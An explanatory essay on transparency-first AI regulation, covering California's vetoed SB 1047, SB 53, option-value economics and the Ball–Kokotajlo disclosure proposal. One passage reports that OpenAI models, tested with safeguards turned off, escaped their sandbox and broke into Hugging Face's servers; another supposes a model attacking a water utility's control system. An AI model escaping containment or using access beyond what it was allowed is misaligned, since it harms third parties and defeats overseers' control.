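# Transparency as evidence-gathering before binding AI regulation

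## Frontier AI companies, the vetoed California bill and the information gap

Under transparency-first regulation of artificial intelligence, governments would begin by requiring the leading AI companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the dangers. Officials would study these disclosures before setting rules on how companies must build or release the systems. The idea gained ground in the United States in late 2024, after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. About two weeks later, Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had supported it, jointly proposed a set of disclosures. In 2025 California enacted its own disclosure law, SB 53. Whether further rules will follow remains an open question.

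Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained software underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and "general-purpose" means that one model can write code, answer medical questions and operate a computer. In the United States, the term "frontier developers" usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training such a model takes so much computing power that legislators use the amount to decide which models to regulate. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 1047 covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, while SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

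### What the companies know first

A frontier model usually exists for weeks or months before the public can use it, and some models are never released. Meanwhile, the developer's staff finish training the model, test it and often use it for their own projects. Outsiders cannot examine it without access, so the company's staff will be the first to see any new ability, such as finding unknown security holes in software.

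Test results stay inside AI companies for a more technical reason. The public version of a model has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to find out how well the model could hack needs a version without them. OpenAI turned the safeguards off to measure this in an internal test in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An outsider who ran the same test on the public version would mostly learn how well the safeguards worked.

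Near misses leave traces in a company's internal logs. During that July test, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KQED found that California law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and state and federal officials could not say how often such incidents had happened at companies that did not disclose them.

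The same episode is a reason not to assume that the companies know everything. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. A company can hold the relevant records without understanding them, and a company required to disclose can report only what its staff have noticed.

Companies voluntarily publish a good deal of information, some of it just what a legislator would want. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in a system card (the report on a model's abilities and tests that a developer publishes at release) that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added those safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al.,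 2025) cites this and similar warnings from OpenAI and Google as evidence that the risks were growing. It also describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

The trouble with voluntary publication is that companies decide when to publish safety information and whether to publish it at all. That same spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Employees had complained about the underlying problem a year earlier in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limits and risks, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid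 oversight.

Anthropic (2024), itself a developer, conceded much the same point in a letter to California's governor about SB 1047. It noted that many companies had detailed safety plans but that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans" or the outcome of tests run under them. Anthropic already had such a plan and stood to gain if the law made less careful rivals write one, so the letter also served its interests. It is still good evidence that the gap was real, because Anthropic was one of the companies whose adherence outsiders could not verify.

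### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before it began training a large model, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". This meant harm from mass-casualty weapons, or from cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes committed by a largely unsupervised model if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and could not have released the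 model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The penalty for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

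A fair amount of SB 1047 was already about disclosure. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, and to report incidents. Unlike a law that only requires transparency, the bill would also have prohibited some conduct by developers.

The industry split over SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. After winning some amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill. Employees of companies that opposed the bill also supported it, and wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers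 to test for severe harms.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that questions of national security belonged to the federal government and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It noted that Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democratic members of Congress from California, also opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, called the requirements "premature".

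Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security (Newsom, 2024). He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of where it was used. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

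Newsom did not define that phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how fast AI abilities have grown, where they are heading and what dangers they bring. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported his announcement the same day that he was working with leading researchers to develop one. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

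In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, read the bill as mainly requiring any company that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing. He found it hard to see how someone who thought safety protocols must be adopted could object to that.

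The threshold objection looks weaker in hindsight, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10^26 figure in it. The demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, but much of the data for a trajectory analysis sits inside the companies, and the veto blocked the audits, test records and incident reports through which the state might have obtained some of it. The study by the governor's group, released in June 2025, did not settle the trajectory. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed significantly over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that partial evidence supported all three views. They recommended policies that would generate more evidence, including public disclosure.

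### Disclosure duties and binding safety rules

A disclosure duty legally requires a company to publish information or report it to government, but not to make its product any safer. A binding safety rule regulates the company's conduct, for example by requiring it to pass a test, add a safeguard or hold back a dangerous model.

SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is a binding safety rule. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which is a disclosure duty. If a developer found that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a disclosure duty would require the company to publish that result but let it release the model immediately, whereas a binding safety rule would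 bar release until the company had fixed the problem.

A disclosure requirement can differ from a rule that binds conduct by only a few words. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amending SB 53 to require them to state whether they could. A law can also fall between the two by making a company follow its own published policy. This binds the company's conduct, but on terms that the company wrote and can usually change.

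Three kinds of company document come up repeatedly in proposals for disclosure:

- A **safety framework** is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's, in early 2025, required a specified set of safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047 was a document of this sort.
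- A **model spec** states how a developer intends its model to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict, for instance when a user asks a chatbot for something that the business running it has ruled out.
- A **safety case** is a written argument, with evidence, that one particular system will not cause unacceptable harm. A safety framework covers whatever the company builds next, whereas a safety case has to stand up for the system in hand.

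Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules on a subject. In the United States, Congress can preempt the states, and under one of its own clauses, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that state laws may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a maximum that they may not. If Congress required developers to publish their test results but let California ban the release of models that failed, the federal law would be a floor. If Congress required the same publication but barred California from adding any requirements, the law would be a ceiling.

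A law can also become a ceiling on regulation in practice, even if no clause makes it one. Legislators have limited time, and once they have passed an AI safety law, they may consider the subject dealt with.

### A first step or a final settlement

In one outcome, disclosure leads to binding safety rules. Companies publish information, officials and researchers learn from it which dangers are real and which safeguards work, and legislators base the rules on those findings. Anthropic's 2024 letter described a similar path. The company thought detailed rules were unwise while the science was so young, but expected that they could make more sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The early end of that range fell in August 2026.

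Disclosure can also be the final settlement, where the duty to publish stays in force but no rule on conduct follows, because a higher government forbids it or because nobody gets around to it. Soon after the veto, a Transformer article proposed testing whether advocates of "evidence-based" policy wanted further rules by asking them to name a trigger, meaning a finding or event that would cause such a rule to take effect. The article suggested that people who would not name one might be interested "merely in forestalling any regulation at all". Anthropic worried that under a law that stopped at transparency, a company could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

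## Why gather evidence before legislating

The case for requiring disclosure first is mainly about timing. Most of its supporters accept that governments may one day need binding safety rules for AI, but doubt that anyone knows enough to write good ones yet. Their argument depends on five premises:

- The risks are uncertain. Nobody can show how likely an AI catastrophe is, or which safeguards would prevent one.
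- Better evidence will come soon, at least if the law makes companies share what they know.
- Early rules are costly and hard to undo.
- Waiting does little irreversible harm.
- Government will act on what it learns.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If no better evidence is coming, a government gains nothing by waiting. If legislators could easily repeal a mistaken rule, they might as well regulate now. And if officials would do nothing even with proof of danger, disclosure would have to help in some other way, such as by embarrassing companies into taking more care.

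Governments deciding whether to regulate AI face what is called the evidence dilemma. They can act early on weak evidence and risk restricting the wrong thing, or wait for strong evidence and risk getting it too late. A disclosure duty should ease this dilemma by making evidence available sooner. Economists worked out much of the reasoning in the 1970s while studying wild land.

### The economics of waiting

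Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should decide whether to develop a piece of land when development is irreversible and the value of preserving the land is not yet known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the simplest form of the model, which has two periods. Developing the land in the first period locks in development for the second, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open. The planner learns what preservation is worth by the start of the second period.

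Let X be the second-period benefit from developed land and Y the benefit from preserved land. A planner who settles everything today can only compare averages, and so expects max(E[X], E[Y]), where E means the expected value. A planner who waits will choose whichever turns out to be larger, and so expects E[max(X, Y)]. The gain from waiting is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]).

The gain from choosing after the facts are in can be zero but never negative, because an informed choice is on average at least as good as an uninformed one. Arrow and Fisher called this gain "quasi-option value". It does not depend on the planner disliking risk. The planner still has to weigh it against what developing the land would have earned in the first period.

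The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest. In its hypothetical numbers, preserving the forest in both periods yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it in the first period and clearing it in the second yields 140 either way. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value, rather than committing to preservation today, can therefore raise the worse outcome from 60 to 140. This advantage disappears if waiting cannot resolve the planner's uncertainty. Its size also varies, and a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites found that it mattered considerably less than the ordinary difficulty of valuing a forest.

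In Arrow and Fisher's model, the irreversible act was development, so planners had a reason to leave the forest standing. People who want disclosure before AI regulation usually treat the regulation as the irreversible act, so they draw the opposite conclusion and let development continue. Someone who thinks that releasing a dangerous AI model is irreversible could use the same formula to argue for holding the model until the evidence is in. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where a government can regret both money it has sunk into cutting emissions and warming it failed to prevent. A legislature can't use the formula alone to decide which regret should concern it more.

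Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information comes with the passage of time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption fits AI poorly, because researchers learn what a model can do largely by building and testing it, and most of what they learn stays with the company. A government that only waited might know little more in three years than it does today. A disclosure duty would let it learn while it waits, which is why supporters regard the duty as different from doing nothing.

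### Collingridge's dilemma and planned adaptation

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is young, governments could control it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted from his book in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then the technology has become entrenched, because other businesses have built on it and people have come to rely on it.

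Collingridge thought governments could soften the dilemma. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and favoring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialized, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its handful of developers and enormous data centers, looks more like the second kind, which is the kind that worried him. His advice would support gathering information early, but hardly supports leaving the technology alone in the meantime.

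Another response is to regulate and then keep revising. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programs that combine an advance commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch with a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-evaluation. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (IRGC, 2018) summarizes a two-day conference on the approach that the International Risk Governance Council held in January 2016. Like disclosure-first proposals, planned adaptation is based on the view that policy should change as knowledge improves. But it starts with a rule already in force, so people and property have some protection while the government learns.

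### The argument comes to AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early case for gathering evidence before legislating on AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They thought governments were learning about AI too slowly and haphazardly, for instance by convening experts after something had gone wrong. They wanted permanent public teams that would test deployed systems for harms, track research progress and watch which abilities were close to practical use. One example they wanted governments to follow was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they worked much better for some groups of people than for others. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such findings continuously.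 Otherwise, they predicted, new systems would catch policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

They also addressed the worry that better evidence might never come. Technologies usually spend years in research before they reach the public, and researchers had recently found "scaling laws", regular relationships that let them roughly forecast how a bigger model will perform. A government that watched closely could therefore get some warning. But their proposal was milder than a disclosure duty. They expected governments to examine what any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. That approach would have suited facial recognition software already on the market, but it would miss a dangerous ability in a model that a company had built and not yet released.

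The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" became prominent during the fight over SB 1047. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, was published on September 24, 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The paper's seventeen authors included Fei-Fei Li, who was about to advise Newsom. They wrote that for "highly committal policy", evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", though a ban on releasing certain models would presumably qualify.

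Proponents of gathering evidence first wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as a search engine. Suppose a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The marginal risk may be small if the same instructions are easy to find online, but it may be large if the chatbot can also work out why a novice's attempt failed. Measuring marginal risk helps avoid blaming AI for dangers that already existed, but someone has to run a careful comparison before the evidence counts.

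The most useful part of the article for later lawmaking is its proposal for a "blueprint" matching possible findings to policy responses, which would be a list of triggers agreed in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks easy might still agree on what a government should do if it did. Much of the quarrel over SB 1047 was about what future models would be able to do, and a blueprint lets both sides discuss responses without settling that question. Bommasani and colleagues left the list for later meetings of experts to write.

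Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, give the fullest version of the argument in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that some government oversight of it is inevitable, and that building the capacity for that oversight will take years. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating now while preparing, at almost any expense to the taxpayer, to regulate competently later. Clark (2026) recommends the idea in his newsletter (*Import AI 456*) as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

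Winter and Bullock cite examples to support the claim that early rules age badly. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have aged just as badly. Within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the threshold would have taken another act of the legislature. But this is partly a drafting problem, and Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition.

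Winter and Bullock would begin with transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, and reporting requirements, which make them give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Audits would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified trigger is met. They expect the early measures to impose very little burden. For example, they estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

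Their main addition to the older proposals is an emphasis on the government's role. Governments need people who can understand the disclosures, and recruiting them at government salaries takes a long time. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Libertarian critics worry that the preparation is itself dangerous, because an agency with experts and powers may look for reasons to use them. In a shorter restatement for the magazine AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise this won't happen. He replies that companies may also want a capable regulator if public demand for regulation surges, because such a regulator could act in a more targeted way.

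### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much each premise matters. Suppose a particular AI danger has a probability p = 0.2 of being real. If it is real and nobody prevents it, the loss will be L = 100 in arbitrary units. A binding rule that prevents it costs C = 15 in the same units, counting both lost innovation and paperwork.

If the legislature acts now, the loss is 15 whether or not the danger is real. If it does nothing, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so given only those choices, it should act.

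Now let it learn first. Disclosure costs d = 1 and reveals whether the danger is real. If the danger is not real, there is nothing more to pay. If it is real, a share s of the loss falls before any later rule can take effect. The government then adopts the rule with probability q, at a cost of 15. If it fails to act, the rest of the loss follows. The expected cost of learning first is

d + p[sL + qC + (1 − q)(1 − s)L].

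When a tenth of the loss comes early (s = 0.1), the expected cost of gathering evidence first is 1 + 0.2[10 + 15q + 90(1 − q)], or 21 − 15q. If the government is certain to act on true evidence (q = 1), the cost is 6, far below the 15 for acting now, because four times out of five no rule is imposed. If it is certain to ignore the evidence (q = 0), the cost rises to 21, slightly worse than doing nothing.

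| Share of the loss that falls before a later rule (s) | Expected cost of learning first | Chance of government action (q) needed to beat doing nothing | Chance of government action (q) needed to beat acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 − 15q | above 0.07 | above 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 21 − 9q | above 0.11 | above 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 21 − 6q | above 0.17 | cannot beat it |

A disclosure law is worth passing if the alternative is no law, even if the government will probably ignore what it learns. If the alternative is a sound binding rule that the legislature could pass today, disclosure is the better choice only if the government is much more likely to act on what it learns. Two people can therefore agree on every number here and still disagree about a disclosure bill, because one thinks the alternative is no law and the other thinks it is a safety rule. After Newsom's veto, the realistic alternative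 in California was arguably no law.

The size of the loss can matter more than anything else. If L rises to 1,000, with s at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the expected early loss alone is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so acting now is better however responsive the government is. If the chance of such a loss is only 1 in 100, an immediate rule isn't worthwhile, because it costs 15 to prevent an expected loss of 10, but learning first is worthwhile if q exceeds about 0.11. The same reasoning therefore leads people to different conclusions about waiting, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

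One of the example's two generous assumptions is that disclosure always reveals the truth. If it exposes a real danger only half the time, the government is half as likely to respond. When s is 0.1, the government must then act on 80 percent of true warnings, instead of 40 percent, for learning first to beat acting now. When s is 0.4, learning first cannot beat acting now at all. Disclosure can also raise false alarms. If a harmless technology looks dangerous a quarter of the time, and the government responds to false alarms as readily as to true ones, unnecessary rules add 3q to the expected cost and raise the 40 percent threshold to 50 percent.

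The other assumption is that a rule prevents all of the remaining loss. If it prevents only 80 percent, acting now costs 15 plus an expected 4 in harm the rule fails to prevent, which is barely better than doing nothing. Learning first then beats acting now at a q of about 0.18. An immediate rule that prevents less than 75 percent of the loss is worse than no rule. Doubt that anyone yet knows how to write a good rule therefore strengthens the case for learning first more than doubt that the danger is real, because disclosure can resolve doubt about the danger only if companies know the answer.

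### Irreversible harm and government follow-through

Nobody has measured s or q for AI, but there is some evidence about each. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) challenges the premise that delay does little irreversible harm. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI development, and he asks whether governments could still impose one if they wanted to later. He lists fifteen developments that would make a halt harder, and judges four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. These five include the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods.

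Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which a government can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it like any other software, and no state could easily prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates that Barnett cites. Even at the lowest rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, using about a ninth of the computing power two years later.

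Barnett's ratings are his own judgments, and he applies them to stopping AI development worldwide, which would require governments to track chips and inspect one another's data centers. A rule that companies must pass a test before release would need much less, and a legislature could probably still adopt one after a few years of delay. Even so, he points out that waiting can make the eventual rule weaker, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose a rule adopted today would prevent the whole loss, but one adopted later would prevent only half of what remains. With s at 0.1, learning first would then cost 21 − 6q, and even a government certain to act on the evidence would do no better than by acting at the start.

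Gathering evidence before legislating assumes that government will act on what it learns, and the American record gives reason to doubt this. Presidents of both parties have ordered agencies to review old regulations in the light of new facts. McCray and colleagues looked for initiatives of this kind, mainly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and found 32. Only five qualified as planned adaptation. Six of the others were promises to review rules every few years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept. Others showed what they call "learning without changing". For example, the federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff could not identify any case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust those rules.

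Five in 32 is about 16 percent. If q were that low for AI, learning first in the worked example would do better than doing nothing but worse than acting now. The comparison is only suggestive, because McCray and colleagues counted programs rather than decisions, and revising an old rule may be harder or easier than writing a new one. In their best case, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with outside scientists checking the evidence. The agency has repeatedly changed its standard for airborne particles as studies showed that smaller particles did more damage. It also missed deadlines, and some reviews began only after courts ordered them, in lawsuits that opponents could bring because the statute set a date.

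The air quality program also weakens the claim that early rules are hard to undo, since its reviews have relaxed some standards and tightened others. The possibility of repeal changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose a third of a rule's cost of 15 is incurred before the evidence arrives, and the rest only if the rule stays in force. A legislature could adopt the rule now, require disclosure as well, and repeal the rule with probability q if the danger proves unreal. The expected cost would be 1 + 5 + 10[0.2 + 0.8(1 − q)], or 16 − 8q. Learning first has a lower expected cost than this plan only if q exceeds about 0.71, rather than 0.4. Winter and Bullock would doubt that repeal is so easy, because they think regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But a legislature that won't repeal a rule after evidence shows it is unnecessary may also fail to pass one that proves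 necessary.

### Process rules and the demand for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to using the argument to reject every AI law until there is strong evidence. A legislature that does this also rejects the laws that would produce that evidence.

To avoid this, Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because the less a government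 knows, the more it gains from making companies assess and document their risks.

They list fifteen such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. By their assessment, in February 2025 the European Union had nine in place and five partly in place, and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

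Their division does not quite match the line between disclosure duties and binding safety rules. The list includes a duty to have an outside party assess the risks of a frontier model. This duty would bind a company's conduct, since a company that had never planned such an assessment would have to commission one and give the assessor access. Yet the company could release the model whatever the assessor found. Process regulation in this sense requires companies to create evidence as well as disclose what they already have. In the worked example, it would raise the chance of discovering a real danger.

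Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is biased as well as thin. Companies publish selectively, and researchers study what they can measure easily. They can readily test whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but they have much more trouble detecting the subtler associations that may affect how it treats a job applicant. Evidence is also skewed toward harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. English-speaking men from a few countries dominate the research community, which may overlook problems such as caste bias in India. The community also tends to prioritize making systems perform well. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only two percent of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology.

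The same article by Hiscott cites a study of several prestigious universities that found 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. A legislature waiting for independent experts to agree may therefore be waiting for people with close ties to the companies it would regulate, though these ties do not show that the experts' results are wrong, or in which direction.

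The most pointed part of the critique is the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook in which an industry funds research that casts doubt on a danger, then argues that the science is too unsettled for action. They set 1965 testimony to Congress on smoking and a 1990 paper against climate action beside a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages do sound alike, which is a reason to ask who benefits from delay. But a scientist with honest doubts would use much the same words, so the likeness cannot settle whether the doubts are sound. Hiscott notes that the analogy is also limited because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas some heads of AI companies warn loudly about theirs. A cynic might say that these warnings make them look like the only people able to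 fix the problem.

Casper and colleagues direct some of this criticism at an article by Bommasani and colleagues. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and the cofounders of several AI firms, had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and the article did not disclose them. In October 2024, a general note was added acknowledging that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. Casper and colleagues also find the article's milestones too vague to tell when anyone has met them. For instance, one milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, but a large database of such risks already existed.

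Defenders of evidence-based policy can fairly reply that the 2024 article reserved its high standard for highly committal policy. It also called for greater transparency, early-warning systems and reporting of harms, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. By 2025, members of the same group were citing tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which industries had exploited uncertainty, and recommending that governments require more disclosure from the major AI companies. They still emphasized marginal risk, which matters even to people worried about catastrophe. If AI adds little to the danger of a biological attack, governments may save more lives by checking who buys the materials.

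The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Both would have governments compel companies to share information, and both would accept ignorance as some reason to hold back on substantive rules. The 2024 article was more hesitant about compelling disclosure, however, and said that the scope of transparency requirements and the right amount of disclosure needed further study. The objection is strong here, because those studies would need the information that companies were withholding. The veto of SB 1047 raised the same problem in practice, because it stopped the bill's process measures along with its substantive ban.

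Opponents of even modest process rules sometimes fear that the information gathered will become an excuse for heavy regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that documents do not regulate anyone by themselves, and that substantive rules would follow only if policymakers found the information persuasive. They add that a democracy should not shield itself from information about the products its citizens use. This answer should reassure companies more than it reassures people who want substantive rules, because policymakers may choose not to act even if the evidence persuades them.

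## The four disclosures Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2024

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published their proposal, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, in Time on October 15, 2024. They wanted frontier developers to announce major new capabilities, publish their model specs, publish their safety cases, and leave employees free to report wrongdoing. Legislators could impose these measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily, and Ball and Kokotajlo thought each measure would help on its own.

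Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. Kokotajlo had spent about two years at OpenAI forecasting how AI would develop and what policies the company would need. He left in April 2024, having lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly once it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He refused to sign exit papers that included a secret promise not to criticize the company, even though he stood to lose shares worth millions of dollars, which made up most of his wealth. After an outcry in the press, OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the shares.

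Kokotajlo told this story soon after the article came out, when he and Ball appeared together on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball said he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe because an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had described the AI world of 2024 so accurately.

Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about SB 1047, but neither felt able to say whether, over the next decade, AI would matter about as much as word processing or would produce something smarter than people. Both also feared that a few people would control AI. Ball imagined the CIA, a trading firm and a drug company having superintelligence while no one else did. In the Time article they warned that if the public was uninformed, harmful laws might pass, or a needed law might not.

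To see what the measures would do, suppose that five months before a planned release, a developer's staff find that their new model can break into a replica of a water utility's control system without human help.

### Notice of a major new capability

Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a "novel and major capability" in a model, as measured by its own safety plan. It would report only that the model had the capability, and could keep the method secret. The federal government's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, could make the announcement without naming the company.

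On the podcast, Ball used Anthropic as his example. Its plan sorted models into numbered safety levels, and its models were then at level 2. Once the company was convinced that a model had reached level 3, the public would hear about it. This could work only if every developer had published a plan, and Ball noted that most, but not all, had.

In the water utility case, the Institute would announce that an unnamed developer had a model that could attack infrastructure by itself. Utilities would have almost five months to improve their defenses. Legislators arguing over whether such a model was possible would know that one existed. If the law required disclosure only at release, they would find out on launch day, or never if the company kept the model for its own use.

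The weakness is that the company decides what counts as major. Its plan might set the threshold at success in half of attempted break-ins. If this model succeeds in four out of ten, the company doesn't have to tell the public. A company could also change the threshold, or avoid running the test, since the duty begins only when someone observes the capability. Ball and Kokotajlo set no deadline, so staff could keep testing for weeks before concluding that the model has the capability.

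Anonymity would probably make companies more willing to report. But a utility that already used AI software would not know whether its supplier had built the dangerous model, and outside researchers could not compare the announcement with the company's plan.

### The model spec

The second measure would make it normal for developers to publish their model specs. OpenAI had already published one, and Anthropic had published the "constitution" it used in training, along with the standing instructions it gave its chatbot, Claude. Ball and Kokotajlo were open to doing this through regulation, industry standards or voluntary promises. They set no publication date and, unlike with safety cases, did not mention redactions.

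They gave three reasons for publishing the document. Users could tell whether odd behavior was a malfunction or a choice by the company, and researchers could collect and study the malfunctions. Outsiders would also spot mistakes in the document, much as programmers find bugs in open-source software. They considered the democratic reason most important, that people deserve to know what principles AI follows as it spreads through the economy and government.

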